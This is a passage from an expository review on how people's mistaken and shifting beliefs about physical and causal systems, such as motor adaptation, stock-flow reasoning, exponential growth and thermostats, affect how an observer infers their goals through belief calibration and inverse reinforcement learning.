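2. **The person responds with a weighted average.** They push back with 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8 newtons.
3. **They revise the probabilities after feeling the result.** The robot is off, but their sense of force is noisy, with a standard deviation of 2 newtons, and they feel a push of 1 newton. This reading is about 20 times more likely under the quiet model, so the probability of the pushing model falls to 0.17.
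4. **They update both models in proportion to these probabilities.** If a model that certainly applies moves 20% of the way towards the reading, the pushing model's force falls from 6 to 5.83 newtons and the quiet model's rises from 0 to 0.17.
5. **They carry the probabilities over to the next trial.** If conditions stay the same from one trial to the next 90% of the time, the probability of a push starts at 0.23. Seeing the red handle again raises it to 0.55, and the person pushes back with about 3.3 newtons.

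The response has fallen by 1.5 newtons, but changes to the stored models account for only about 0.1 of that. The rest comes from the change in probabilities, which Heald and colleagues call apparent learning. A different handle color could have had a similar effect without any learning. If the handle had been blue, and blue had been paired with the quiet robot as often as red was with the pushing one, the person would have pushed back with only 1.2 newtons on the first trial.

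In the notation of reward inference, the person's dynamics belief is a mixture:

B(s'|s,a) = Σ p(c) × B_c(s'|s,a)

B_c is stored model c, and p(c) is the probability that it applies, given the cues and what has happened so far. An observer who measures 4.8 newtons and treats it as a fixed belief will be wrong as soon as the probabilities change, even if both stored models stay the same.

In the full theory, people also create a new model when none of their stored models explains the force. A sudden force should therefore produce a new model, whereas people can adapt to a gradual one by adjusting a model they already have. This may explain why training with a gradual force leaves a larger after-effect when people move a handle detached from the robot. They would have changed their usual model of reaching instead of building a separate one for the robot.

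### Beliefs that come back

To test the theory, Heald and colleagues trained eight people for 125 trials against one force, then gave them 15 trials with the opposite force, which brought their responses back to nearly zero. During a long series of trials between the virtual walls that followed, people pushed for a while as if to counter the original force again. According to the theory, the second force had not erased the first model, and people soon judged that the more common force had probably returned.

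Eight other people had the same training, but the original force came back for two trials near the start of the final series. Their old response returned strongly and was still present when the experiment ended, more than 140 trials later. A rival model, which adds together a fast memory and a slow memory, predicts that the response fades quickly. Contextual inference fitted better for six of the eight people in each group, though these groups are small. An observer who had calibrated a model of the person after the opposite force would have concluded that the person expected almost no push, and two trials of the original force would then have made that estimate wrong.

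Another experiment tested whether people update several models at once. Twenty-four people learned that one force went with one cue and the opposite force with another. The researchers then gave them single trials in which the cue and the force sometimes conflicted, and measured how much their response to the first cue changed. The response changed most when both the cue and the force matched the model for the first cue, least when neither did, and by an intermediate amount when they conflicted. Before training, neither the cue nor the force made a significant difference. People therefore seem to partly update a model when they are only partly sure it applies.

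Other theories explain some of these results without assuming that people calculate probabilities. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* argues that a cue can trigger a learned response by association, much as a bell does in classical conditioning. The simple version of this theory doesn't explain why old responses come back on their own or why people relearn a force faster the second time. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* offers another alternative to contextual inference, but in both theories people's internal models can change without any immediate change in behaviour. If so, an observer can't be sure that a calibration still holds just because the person is behaving as before.

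### A joystick that keeps changing

The problem so far has been beliefs that change when the observer expects them to stay the same, but people can also keep a belief after the world has changed. In *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* (Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022), 15 people used a joystick to steer to a remembered target on a virtual plain. Each person did about 1,450 trials and never found out how close they had come.

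The joystick's lag varied from trial to trial. With a lag of 0.6 seconds, the stick's position more or less set the person's speed, as in ordinary driving. With a lag of 3 seconds, it mostly set their acceleration, as on an icy road, and they had to start braking much earlier. The researchers adjusted the top speed so that reaching a typical target took about the same time at any lag. People saw the ground moving on some trials, sat in the dark on a platform that moved them on others, and had both visual and motion cues on the rest.

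People braked more when the lag was longer, but not enough to compensate, so they still travelled further for a given target. The correlation between the lag and the error in distance was 0.52 in the dark and 0.36 with vision alone. The braking adjustment was much weaker in the dark.

The researchers explain this as a biased estimate of the lag. A person combines what they sense with a prior expectation, as in the noisy-Newton account:

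log(estimated lag) = w × log(true lag) + (1 − w) × log(expected lag)

The weight w depends on how reliable the person's senses are. The average fitted values imply a weight of about 0.51 with vision alone and 0.08 in the dark. Suppose the expected lag is 1.8 seconds, close to the centre of the lags in the experiment, and the target is 4 metres away. If the person steers perfectly for the lag they believe in, and doesn't correct themselves on the way, they will stop here:

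| True lag | Estimated lag and stopping point, with vision | Estimated lag and stopping point, in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| **0.6 seconds** | 1.0 seconds, 3.7 metres | 1.6 seconds, 3.3 metres |
| **3 seconds** | 2.3 seconds, 4.6 metres | 1.9 seconds, 5.1 metres |

An observer who assumes the person in the dark knows the true lag of 3 seconds will place the target at 5.1 metres, but one who knows the person expects a lag of about 1.9 seconds will correctly place it at 4 metres. This calculation leaves out that the real participants also tended to stop short overall.

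In the dark, the person's estimate hardly changes when the true lag becomes five times as long. A calibration done in the dark would therefore carry over well to a joystick with a different lag, even though the person uses both badly. It would carry over less well to the same joystick with the lights on.

The researchers chose the model's parameters to make each person's believed stopping points cluster, so it isn't surprising that the errors the model attributes to people's beliefs no longer depend on the lag. The comparisons with other models are more informative. A model in which people assumed the same lag on every trial did about as well in the dark but failed when people could see. A model in which people in the dark reused their estimate from the last trial with vision also failed, because it predicted a weaker bias than they showed. Stavropoulos and colleagues point out that feedback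 might have removed the bias. Most people who operate a real machine can see where they end up, unlike the people in this study.

### Catching without gravity

Astronauts do get feedback, but they too keep an old belief. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* describes an experiment by McIntyre and colleagues (2001) in which astronauts' early catches after two weeks in orbit showed that they still expected gravity to act on the ball, even though everything they saw and felt indicated that they were weightless.

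To see how large the error might be, suppose an astronaut starts to move when they expect the ball to arrive in τ seconds. If they expect gravity g and the ball is travelling at speed v, they will start when it is vτ + ½gτ² away. Without gravity, the ball takes τ + ½gτ²/v seconds to cover that distance, so the astronaut moves too early by ½gτ²/v, which is larger for slower balls. If g is Earth's gravity and τ is 0.2 seconds, they will be about 0.1 seconds early for a ball moving at 2 metres per second and 0.2 seconds early for one at 1 metre per second.

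Lacquaniti and colleagues find these errors striking because people can see constant speed well. On Earth, people accurately time their movements to a target that crosses in front of them at constant speed. The errors appear when the target seems to be coming down. The belief in gravity therefore depends on context, since the direction of motion triggers it, but it changes slowly when gravity is gone.

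The astronauts failed to adapt, but a calibration made on the ground would still apply in orbit. An observer who had measured an astronaut's timing on the ground could attribute the same belief to the astronaut when interpreting their catches in orbit. If the observer assumed instead that the astronaut had adjusted to weightlessness, movements that came too early would look deliberate.

People can adjust to some extent. The same article reports that people in virtual reality adapt to other strengths of gravity within a few trials, though they never do as well as with Earth's. *Realizing the gravity of the simulation* finds that adapting to simulated low gravity changes how people prepare their movements. The type of response probably matters too, since people in an earlier experiment expected gravity when they punched a ball but not when they clicked a mouse.

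### What predicts transfer?

A new belief about a tool carries over best when the person uses the same tool in the same way, attributes their errors to the same cause, and sees cues that were present in training. Even turning a tool in the hand can limit transfer. In *Multiple Grasp-Specific Representations of Tool Dynamics Mediate Skillful Manipulation* (Ingram, Howard and colleagues, 2010), people rotated a virtual tool held at different angles. At every angle, they could tell from the tool's shape which way it would push, but they had to learn from experience how hard. This learning carried over only partly to other angles. In terms of the earlier distinction between laws and parameters, people applied the right law at every angle but had to relearn the parameter's value.

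Familiarity also affects whether learned dynamics carry over to a new arm position. Ahmed, Wolpert and Flanagan (2008), in *Flexible Representations of Dynamics Are Used in Object Manipulation*, found that people represent simple or familiar dynamics relative to the object, and complex or unfamiliar ones relative to the arm. For example, someone who has learned a hammer's dynamics relative to the hammer should be able to use it with their arm in a new position. Someone who has learned an odd force relative to their arm may expect a push in the wrong direction after the same change. *Error prediction determines the coordinate system* suggests that people combine both kinds of representation and rely more on the one that is less prone to error in the current posture. An observer who wants a calibration to transfer should therefore keep the person's posture the same, especially if the machine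 is unfamiliar.

It is harder to say which cues matter. People who learn two opposing forces tend to confuse them. Cothros, Wong and Gribble (2008), in *Distinct Haptic Cues Do Not Reduce Interference when Learning to Reach*, found that differently shaped handles didn't reduce this confusion. But Heald, Ingram and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple motor memories are learned to control different points on a tool*, found that people could learn opposing forces if each was paired with a different point on the same tool. King (2025) has since tested, in virtual reality, whether a tool's appearance or movement helps people keep separate models for tools that need opposite corrections.

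People in the 2018 experiment formed separate memories for two points on a tool only if the points were associated with different forces. Someone who has always found two tools alike may therefore hold one belief about both, while someone who has felt them behave differently may hold a separate belief about each. To predict whether a calibration will carry over from one tool to the other, an observer needs to know the person's experience with each tool and can't rely on how similar the tools look.

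## Do beliefs about causal systems other than moving objects shift in the same way?

Someone who misjudges how a tool will push back feels the mistake at once. Savings, epidemics and central heating also change according to rules, but they respond over hours or years, so people have fewer chances to check their expectations against what happened. A person who saves little or turns the heating right up may want something unusual or have a false belief about how the system works.

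### Water in a tub and people in a shop

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the water in a bathtub. It changes only through its flows:

S(t+1) = S(t) + inflow − outflow

The water level in a bathtub rises whenever more water comes in than goes out, even while someone is turning the tap down. If the flow from the tap drops from 10 litres a minute to 7 and the drain removes 5 litres a minute, the tub still gains 2 litres every minute.

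Many people expect a stock, such as the number of people in a store, to follow the same pattern as its flows, an error that Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, call the correlation heuristic. They gave 173 students on a graduate course at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. More people entered than left until minute 13, and after that more left, so the store was fullest at minute 13. It was emptiest at the end. Almost all the students could read the graph, since 96% found the minute when most people entered. But only 44% knew when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest, although all of them had taken calculus. The most common wrong answer for when it was fullest was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most.

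The researchers then tried four displays of a shorter, 12-minute version with new MIT students, and three cover stories for the original graph with undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon:

| Version | Number of people | Found the highest point of the stock | Found the lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Line graph** | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| **Bar graph** | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| **Table of numbers** | 78 | 54% | 45% |
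| **Written sentences** | 59 | 47% | 42% |
| **Store** | 18 | 22% | 17% |
| **Distance between two cars** | 16 | 38% | 31% |
| **Water in a bathtub** | 13 | 23% | 31% |

No difference between displays or between cover stories was statistically significant. This is quite good evidence that the display matters little, but weak evidence about the cover story. With 13 people in the bathtub group, the experiment would probably have missed a difference as large as the one in Michigan, where 66% of answers were correct for water leaving a curved tube and 39% for a ball.

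An incentive to answer correctly didn't improve first attempts either. Thirty-two undergraduates at George Mason University could leave a one-hour session as soon as they had answered everything correctly. On their first attempt, 16% identified the fullest moment, compared with 19% of students who had no such incentive. The experimenter told them which answers were wrong, and by the sixth attempt 81% had identified it, though some may have done so by ruling out wrong answers.

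Difficulty with stock-flow problems persists across settings, like the belief that heavy things fall much faster. But *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the usual test may hide an understanding that people have. Removing the graph made little difference in the MIT experiment, but people still had to make sense of 24 numbers, so a simpler format might reveal more understanding.

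Switching between a graph and a table also changed the kind of mistakes people made more than it changed their accuracy. Among students who answered incorrectly when asked when the number of people present was highest, 44% of those with a line graph chose the point where arrivals most exceeded departures. Only 3% of those with a table did so, and most of the others in the table group said that the answer could not be determined. The correlation heuristic seems to depend partly on a visible peak, so an observer who calibrates on graphs can expect the same person to struggle with a table, but not to make the same error.

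One experiment gave 37 undergraduates two problems. They first wrote down how many people would be in an initially empty store after each minute if 10 entered and 5 left per minute. Eighteen got this wrong, mostly by answering 5 for every minute instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. None of those 18 could then find the fullest moment on a second simple graph, while 10 of the other 19 could. Failure on the first problem therefore predicted the result on the second much better than success did.

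When the error carries over, it can change what an observer infers about people's values. When Cronin and colleagues wrote, humans were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. They cite experiments in which most adults thought concentrations would follow the same pattern as emissions. Someone with this belief may support a small cut in emissions because they want concentrations to fall. An observer who assumes the person understands accumulation will conclude that they don't mind concentrations continuing to rise.

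### An epidemic described in two ways

In exponential growth, each increase adds to the base for the next one. If 974 people have a disease and the number grows by 9% a day, the first day adds 88 cases. By day 30 there are 12,923 cases, 1,067 of them new that day. Someone who expects another 88 every day will predict only about 3,600 by then.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described such an epidemic to 227 people, nearly all Swiss university students, in March 2020. They asked for intuitive answers without a calculator. About half the students read a daily growth rate and the rest read a doubling time, which described almost exactly the same growth. These were the median answers:

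| Question about day 30 | Correct answer | Given a growth rate | Given a doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases, growing by 9% a day or doubling every 8 days** | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| **Cases, growing by 26% a day or doubling every 3 days** | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| **Cases avoided by slowing the fast growth to the slow rate** | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Most students also thought that the other participants would underestimate the fast epidemic, so knowing about the bias didn't protect them from it.

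An observer might try to describe the error with a single parameter. In a model by Stango and Zinman, which Schonger and Sele discuss, a person compounds growth correctly but for too little time:

believed cases = starting cases × (1 + growth rate)^(β × days)

An accurate person has β = 1. For students who saw a growth rate, the median answers fit a β of 0.63 for the slow epidemic and 0.39 for the fast one, as if the epidemics had grown for 19 and 12 days instead of 30. For those who saw a doubling time, the values are about 1.05 and 0.80. Here, a β fitted at one speed does not carry over to the other, even when the wording stays the same. An observer who applied the growth-rate group's 0.63 to the fast epidemic would predict an answer of about 78,000, five times the actual median.

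The wording may affect answers by changing the method people use, although the effect resembles the wording effects in motion problems. People given a doubling time can count doublings. Thirty days is nearly four eight-day doublings, and four doublings take 974 to 15,584, close to the median answer of 15,000. The fast epidemic requires ten doublings, and the median answer of 256,000 is what people would get by doubling 1,000 eight times. People given a growth rate of 26% have no such easy method, because they would have to multiply by 1.26 thirty times. This would make the effect similar to the one with balance beams, where people used a rule when it gave them an answer and simulated when it didn't. Schonger and Sele didn't record how students reached their answers. Giving both groups a calculator would help test this explanation, since the gap between them should shrink if they differ only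 in how they calculate.

The last question in the table also tests whether one person's forecasts are consistent. Every student estimated the fast epidemic, the slow epidemic and the cases avoided, and the third answer should equal the difference between the other two. Among students who saw the third question first, their answer, based on a fitted line, was only 37% of the difference between their own two estimates with growth rates, and 14% with doubling times. Among those who had already made the two estimates, the figures were 69% and 81%. Belief sharing therefore failed between questions about the same epidemic that the same student answered in one session. The people who watched the cannonball were similarly inconsistent when a question left out one of the objects.

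Suppose a voter rejects health measures that would cost 100 million francs and turn the fast epidemic into the slow one. An observer who assumes that the voter knows the true effect will conclude that the voter values each avoided infection at less than about 100 francs. If the voter expects the measures to prevent only 8,600 infections, the refusal shows only that the voter values each one at less than about 11,600 francs. If the voter has read about doubling times and expects the measures to prevent 82,000, the limit is about 1,200 francs. The voter's concern for other people could be the same in all three cases.

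People's mistakes about growth may still be partly stable. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) measured the bias in a representative sample of Americans and classed about a third as fully biased, meaning that they treat growth as linear. People with a larger bias tended to have accumulated fewer assets. If they underestimate compound interest, an observer who overlooks this will mistake their low savings for impatience. But the link doesn't prove that the bias causes low savings, because people with less schooling might both misjudge growth and earn less.

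### Two theories of a thermostat

A typical home furnace runs at a constant rate. The thermostat switches it on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room reaches it. Turning the dial higher makes the furnace run longer but doesn't warm the room any faster.

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan about how they used their thermostats. Some held this feedback theory, while others held what he calls the valve theory, in which the thermostat works like a tap or a car's accelerator and a higher setting produces heat faster. He estimated from a few small studies that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. In one of these studies, 62% of residents of 38 houses in Wales thought that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster.

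Suppose a room is at 15°C, the furnace warms it by 2.5 degrees an hour, and the householder wants it at 20°C. A householder with the feedback theory sets the dial to 20 and waits two hours. One with the valve theory sets it to 28 to warm the room faster, intending to turn it down later. An observer who assumes everyone holds the feedback theory will infer that the second householder wants the room at 28°C. The observer can correct this mistake if the householder turns the dial down after two hours, but if the householder falls asleep first, the room will keep warming to 28°C and the observer will think the inference was right.

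The feedback theory can mislead people too. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no point in lowering the heating at night, because he thought warming the house again would use more fuel than keeping it warm. But a cooler house loses less heat, so lowering the setting saves fuel. An observer who assumed the husband knew this would conclude that he was willing to pay for a warm house while he slept.

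A high setting doesn't always come from a false belief, though. Walls and furniture warm up more slowly than air, so someone who comes in from the cold may need warmer air than usual to feel comfortable. They may understand the thermostat and want a hotter room for an hour. A normal setting doesn't prove that someone holds the feedback theory, either. A man Kempton calls Bill thought a high setting would heat the house faster, but sometimes chose a moderate one because he felt that turning it up was sinful.

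This makes people's settings hard to interpret without other evidence. Kempton examined hourly records from two of 26 similar houses in New Jersey. In one, residents mostly changed the setting around waking, bedtime, meals and trips out. In the other, someone adjusted it at least once an hour during the waking day, and the settings ranged from 16°C to 29°C over two years. Kempton attributes the second pattern to the valve theory, but he couldn't interview the residents, and he acknowledges that a family disagreement about the temperature could produce the same pattern. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* reports that about a quarter of households in 47 flats made few or no changes to their radiator settings over a year. A setting that a resident never chose is weak evidence of what they believe or want.

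People can also switch between the two theories. Kempton cites unpublished data from Gentner and Tenney, who asked 43 students how they would heat a cold house as fast as possible. Between 24% and 46% said they would set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted, depending on which comparable situations the researchers had asked about beforehand. Similarly, people drew a straighter path when they thought of a curved tube as a hose. An earlier question can remind people of how a tap works or suggest something else.

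The interviews changed at least one person's belief. While trying to explain why his parents' furnace turned itself on and off at night, Bill worked out part of the feedback theory. Seven months later he said he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before. An observer who inferred Bill's beliefs from the end of that interview would have attributed the right theory to him and then misread his thermostat settings at home.

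### One boiler, two radiators

People also have beliefs about which parts of a system affect which others. Suppose one boiler heats a radiator in the kitchen and another in the bedroom. A causal diagram of this has an arrow from the boiler to each radiator and none between them. Once someone knows that the boiler is on, the kitchen radiator should therefore tell them nothing more about the bedroom one:

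P(bedroom warm | boiler on, kitchen cold) = P(bedroom warm | boiler on)

If a boiler is on and each of its two radiators independently works 90% of the time, the bedroom radiator has a 90% chance of being warm even when the kitchen one is cold. This is an example of the Markov condition, and psychologists say that the boiler "screens off" one radiator from the other.

People regularly break this rule by treating the two effects as linked. Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, found such violations in five experiments. He describes them as a tendency to reason by association, but notes that some came from deliberate thinking.

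How often people break the rule depends on the mechanism they imagine. In three experiments reported in *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning* (Park and Sloman, 2013), people broke the rule more often when the causal links worked by the same mechanism than when they worked by different ones. The experiments covered both common causes, like the boiler, and chains of causes. Some described the causes in words, while others let people learn from observation.

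Park and Sloman suggest that people infer something the diagram leaves out. For example, someone might assume that one pump supplies both radiators. If the pump is the only part that ever fails, a cold kitchen radiator means the bedroom one must be cold too. This person is reasoning correctly about a system with an extra part. People in the maze experiments planned with fewer objects than the observer could see, whereas here they may be reasoning with one more part than the diagram shows.

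Suppose this person notices that the kitchen radiator is cold while the boiler is on, and carries an electric heater into the bedroom without checking the radiator there. An observer who relies on the diagram thinks the bedroom is probably already warm and concludes that the person wants it unusually hot. Asking the person what connects the radiators would reveal that they have a pump in mind, though the question might also make someone think of a pump for the first time.

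The way a system is described can subtly change the mechanism people imagine. Mayrhofer and Waldmann found in *Agents and Causes* that the size of the violations depended on which part of the system people saw as active. If the boiler sends out heat, a cold radiator may suggest that the boiler isn't sending properly, which would affect both rooms. If each radiator draws heat from the boiler, the fault is more likely to be in the cold radiator alone.

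Experience with a system can bring people closer to the rule. In 2017, Rehder and Waldmann compared people who read a description of a system's causes with people who saw samples of its data, and those who read the description deviated more from the rule. Similarly, people did better at catching a pendulum's ball than at drawing its path from a diagram. An observer who calibrates with a written description may therefore overestimate how strongly a person will link two parts of a system they know from use.

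Time pressure seems to matter less. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, people violated the rule for both common causes and chains, and neither the deadline nor their response time significantly changed the size of the error. One might have expected a short deadline to increase the violations under the existing model that Rehder (2025) applies in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, in which people reason correctly if they have enough mental resources and make systematic errors if they don't. Given these results, an observer who measures this error in someone with plenty of time has some reason to expect it when that person is in a hurry, as long as the person still imagines the same mechanism.

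## What happens to an inferred reward when the belief changes between tasks?

An observer who is wrong about what someone expects their actions to do can infer the wrong reward. For example, a householder who thinks a thermostat works like a tap may turn it up high to heat the house faster, and an observer who doesn't know this will infer that they want a very hot house. Calibration, which first estimates the person's beliefs from other tasks, should prevent this. Reddy and colleagues developed a general method for it in 2018, and it recovered rewards well from simulated users whose beliefs were designed to stay the same. But if a person's belief changes between the calibration tasks and the target task, an observer who calibrates can do worse than one who assumes that the person understands the physics.

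### Estimating one belief from several tasks

The method starts with a record of which action the person took in each state of the calibration tasks. The observer has to estimate the belief from these actions alone and can't use what happened next, because a person with a false belief expected something else to happen.

Three equations link the actions to the belief B. The first two write out, for task i, the exponential choice rule and the score introduced earlier:

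πᵢ(a|s) = exp Qᵢ(s,a) / Σ exp Qᵢ(s,a')

Qᵢ(s,a) = Σ B(s'|s,a) × [Rᵢ(s,a,s') + γVᵢ(s')]

The value of a state combines the scores of all the actions available there:

Vᵢ(s) = log Σ exp Qᵢ(s,a)

Researchers call these scores soft Q-values because V is a smoothed version of the best score that also gives some weight to the other actions. B appears only in the equation for Q, which is the soft Bellman equation. The reward, scores and values have a subscript because they differ between tasks. B has no subscript because belief sharing assumes that it is the same for every task.

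The method looks for the belief and the scores that make the person's actions as probable as possible while satisfying the Bellman equation in every task. In practice it minimises this cost:

−Σ log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) × Σ δᵢ(s,a)²

δ is the amount by which a score departs from the Bellman equation, and ρ determines how much such departures count. Without the second term, the scores could fit the actions perfectly and reveal nothing about B.

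Suppose a player is one step from a flag on the left. Reaching it is worth 2 points, anything else is worth nothing, and the game ends after one step. The player presses the right arrow 88% of the time, so the scores for right and left must differ by log(0.88/0.12), which is about 2. By the Bellman equation, the difference is also 2 × (the player's probability that right leads to the flag − the player's probability that left does). The player must therefore be almost certain that the right arrow moves them left.

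The observer then holds B fixed in the target task and uses a standard inverse reinforcement learning method to find the reward that best explains the person's actions under B. If the same player presses the right arrow in a game where the observer doesn't know the flag's position, the observer infers that the flag is on the left. But if the player has since worked out what the arrows do, the flag is actually on the right.

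### What the experiments tested

Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on simulated users who had to reach a target in a grid of 49 squares. The users had the four direction keys mixed up, so a key they thought would take them left might take them down. An inverse reinforcement learning method failed to learn the users' rewards when it assumed they knew what each key did, but it learned accurate rewards when it used an estimate of what they believed the keys did. Estimating the belief and the reward at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the belief first.

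Each simulated user had the same keys mixed up in the same way throughout, so the design guaranteed that calibration would transfer. The experiment shows that the method works if its assumptions hold, but it didn't test whether they do.

Other simulations show what kinds of false belief the method can find. One simulated user thought that an object had no inertia and that the arrow keys set its speed, when they really set its acceleration. The method correctly recovered this belief from 49 tasks with different targets, but the researchers had given it a set of equations that included the user's false law of motion. The method had much more trouble when the keys were mixed up differently in each square than when the mix-up was the same everywhere.

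The experiment with people used the estimated belief to help them play Lunar Lander, not to infer rewards. When one of the 12 players pressed a key, a program worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go next, then fired whichever thrusters would bring the craft closest to that state in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often with this help. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

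The nine tasks differed only in their landing sites, but the study provides some evidence of transfer between people. The program helped each player using a belief estimated from earlier players' unassisted games, and a later estimate from the player's own games was the same. However, the method chose among only 100 random settings of the game's physics, so it might have missed small differences between players.

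The paper cites Caramazza, McCloskey and Green's 1981 study of people's predictions as evidence that people's beliefs about dynamics are wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* cites the same study to justify simulating a pilot who misjudges engine power. But these predictions are a poor guide to how people act, at least for the pendulum. Nearly all the San Diego students whose drawings matched a heuristic acted according to Newtonian physics.

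### Two bins and one release

Suppose someone controls a carrier that moves at 2 metres per second, 1.25 metres above the floor. With gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared, a ball dropped from it takes half a second to fall and travels 1 metre forward. One bin stands 3 metres along the carrier's path and another at 4 metres. The person's answers to an earlier questionnaire showed the straight-down belief. They now release the ball at 3 metres.

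| Belief behind the release | Bin the person wants | Inferred from the questionnaire | Inferred from the true physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight-down** | 3 metres | 3 metres | 4 metres |
| **Newtonian** | 4 metres | 3 metres | 4 metres |

If the person acts on the belief they expressed in the questionnaire, calibrating the observer to their answers prevents a mistake about their goal. If they instead act on Newtonian physics, the ball lands in the bin they wanted, but the calibrated observer concludes that they missed. Calibration causes this error, since an observer who had never seen the questionnaire would have inferred the right goal.

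When the observer has no other reason to favour either bin, calibration helps only if more than half of the people who give the straight-down answer also act on it. The earlier evidence on this is mixed. The children in Krist's study acted on their straight-down belief, but most of the San Diego students who drew straight lines did not act on them. A questionnaire about dropping might therefore be useful for interpreting drops but misleading for catches.

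An observer who is unsure which belief the person is using can keep both possibilities open. Let q be the probability that they are using the Newtonian belief when they let go. Suppose the two bins are equally likely beforehand, and that people's releases vary around the intended point with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. There are four combinations of bin and belief:

| Bin | Belief | Intended release | Relative likelihood of a release at 3 metres |
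|---|---|---|---|
| **4 metres** | Newtonian | 3 metres | 1 |
| **3 metres** | Straight-down | 3 metres | 1 |
| **3 metres** | Newtonian | 2 metres | 0.0003 |
| **4 metres** | Straight-down | 4 metres | 0.0003 |

Bayes' rule then gives:

P(4-metre bin | release at 3 metres) = [q + 0.0003 × (1 − q)] / 1.0003

If q is 0.3, the probability of the 4-metre bin is 0.3001. This is almost exactly the probability that the person is using the Newtonian belief, so the observer's conclusion about the goal depends almost entirely on what they assumed about the belief. Watching the person release ten balls at 3 metres wouldn't help if the person had the same goal and belief each time. An observer who trusts the questionnaire completely sets q to 0 and becomes more than 99.9% sure of the 3-metre bin.

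Outside information about the goal does help. If the observer already thinks the 4-metre bin is three times as likely as the other to be the goal, and q is 0.2, the odds on it are 3 × (0.2/0.8), or 0.75. This gives a probability of about 43%, compared with 20% when the bins were equally likely.

Averaging the two beliefs can imply a target where there is no bin. With k = 0.5 in the release formula, the observer assumes the person thinks the ball will travel half a metre forward, so a release at 3 metres implies a target at 3.5 metres, which matches no bin.

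If the observer has to choose a bin anyway, using the average belief leads them to treat small accidents as evidence of what the person wanted. Someone with this belief would aim to let go at 2.5 metres for the near bin and 3.5 metres for the far one. The observer would therefore be 83% sure that the person wanted the far bin after a release at 3.1 metres, and 83% sure that they wanted the near one after a release at 2.9 metres. But these releases differ by only 20 centimetres, which is less than one standard deviation of release noise. An observer who kept the two beliefs separate and thought them equally likely would give each bin a probability of about 50% in both cases.

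### Estimating the belief and the reward together

An observer who estimates the belief and the reward from the same behaviour doesn't need to rely on calibration transfer. *Inverse Rational Control* does this for a simulated animal that forages at two boxes. The animal thinks food appears and disappears faster than it really does, and its reward function penalises some actions. The method recovers both the false beliefs about these rates and the penalties. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to continuous movement, for agents that see the world only partly and through noise that the observer can't measure. Kwon and colleagues also validate the method on simulated agents, whose real beliefs and rewards they know.

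Instead of calibration transfer, this approach assumes that the agent acts rationally given its beliefs and that those beliefs stay the same throughout. It also assumes that the agent knows the structure of the task and is wrong only about parameter values.

The observer can work out both the belief and the goal of each drop if the person sometimes aims at each of the two bins. A Newtonian belief then produces releases at about 2 and 3 metres, while a straight-down belief produces releases at about 3 and 4 metres. If every release is at 3 metres, however, the two explanations fit equally well. Releases at all three points would suggest that the person changed beliefs during the task, which a model with one belief can't represent.

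### What the theorems cover

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who assumes nothing about how a person plans can learn nothing about that person's reward from their behavior. A "planner" is whatever turns a person's reward into a policy, including all their biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. They prove this with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

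The usual ambiguities in reward inference shrink when the observer sees the person in more environments, but this one need not. Preferring simple explanations doesn't remove it either. Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations that are at least as simple as any realistic one:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- At each moment, the person wants only to take the action they take.
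- The person wants to avoid those actions and always picks whatever they want least.

Rawat and Rust describe an explanation similar to the second. If an observer sets the reward for each action to log π(a|s), the resulting model fits the person's behaviour perfectly. But this reward includes the effects of the old dynamics, so the model can predict wrongly when the dynamics change.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the observer knows the real dynamics, and any false belief about them is part of the unknown planner. Assuming instead that the person plans well under some unknown belief would still leave too many possible rewards. Someone who thinks their actions don't affect the outcome has no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behaviour is consistent with any goal for that outcome.

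In the calibration tasks, the observer knows what the person wants, which is information the theorem leaves out. This narrows down what the person could believe in those tasks. But when the person with the two bins lets go at 3 metres, the observer can't tell from the release whether that belief has carried over. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers always need some assumptions that they can't derive from behaviour. One such assumption is that the belief inferred from calibration still holds in the new task.

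Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions are continuous, a slightly wrong model of a person can lead an observer to infer a badly wrong reward. This can happen no matter how small the difference is between the person's policy and the one the observer expects, and whatever caused the difference, including a false belief. Their proof changes the probabilities of exactly the actions the observer happened to see, which they think is unlikely to happen in practice.

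The encouraging result requires behaviour to change smoothly with the reward. An action that becomes less attractive as some part of the reward increases can't later become more attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most:

(2/c) × D

D measures how much the person's policy differs from the one the observer expects. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two probability distributions, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the person's behaviour depends on the reward.

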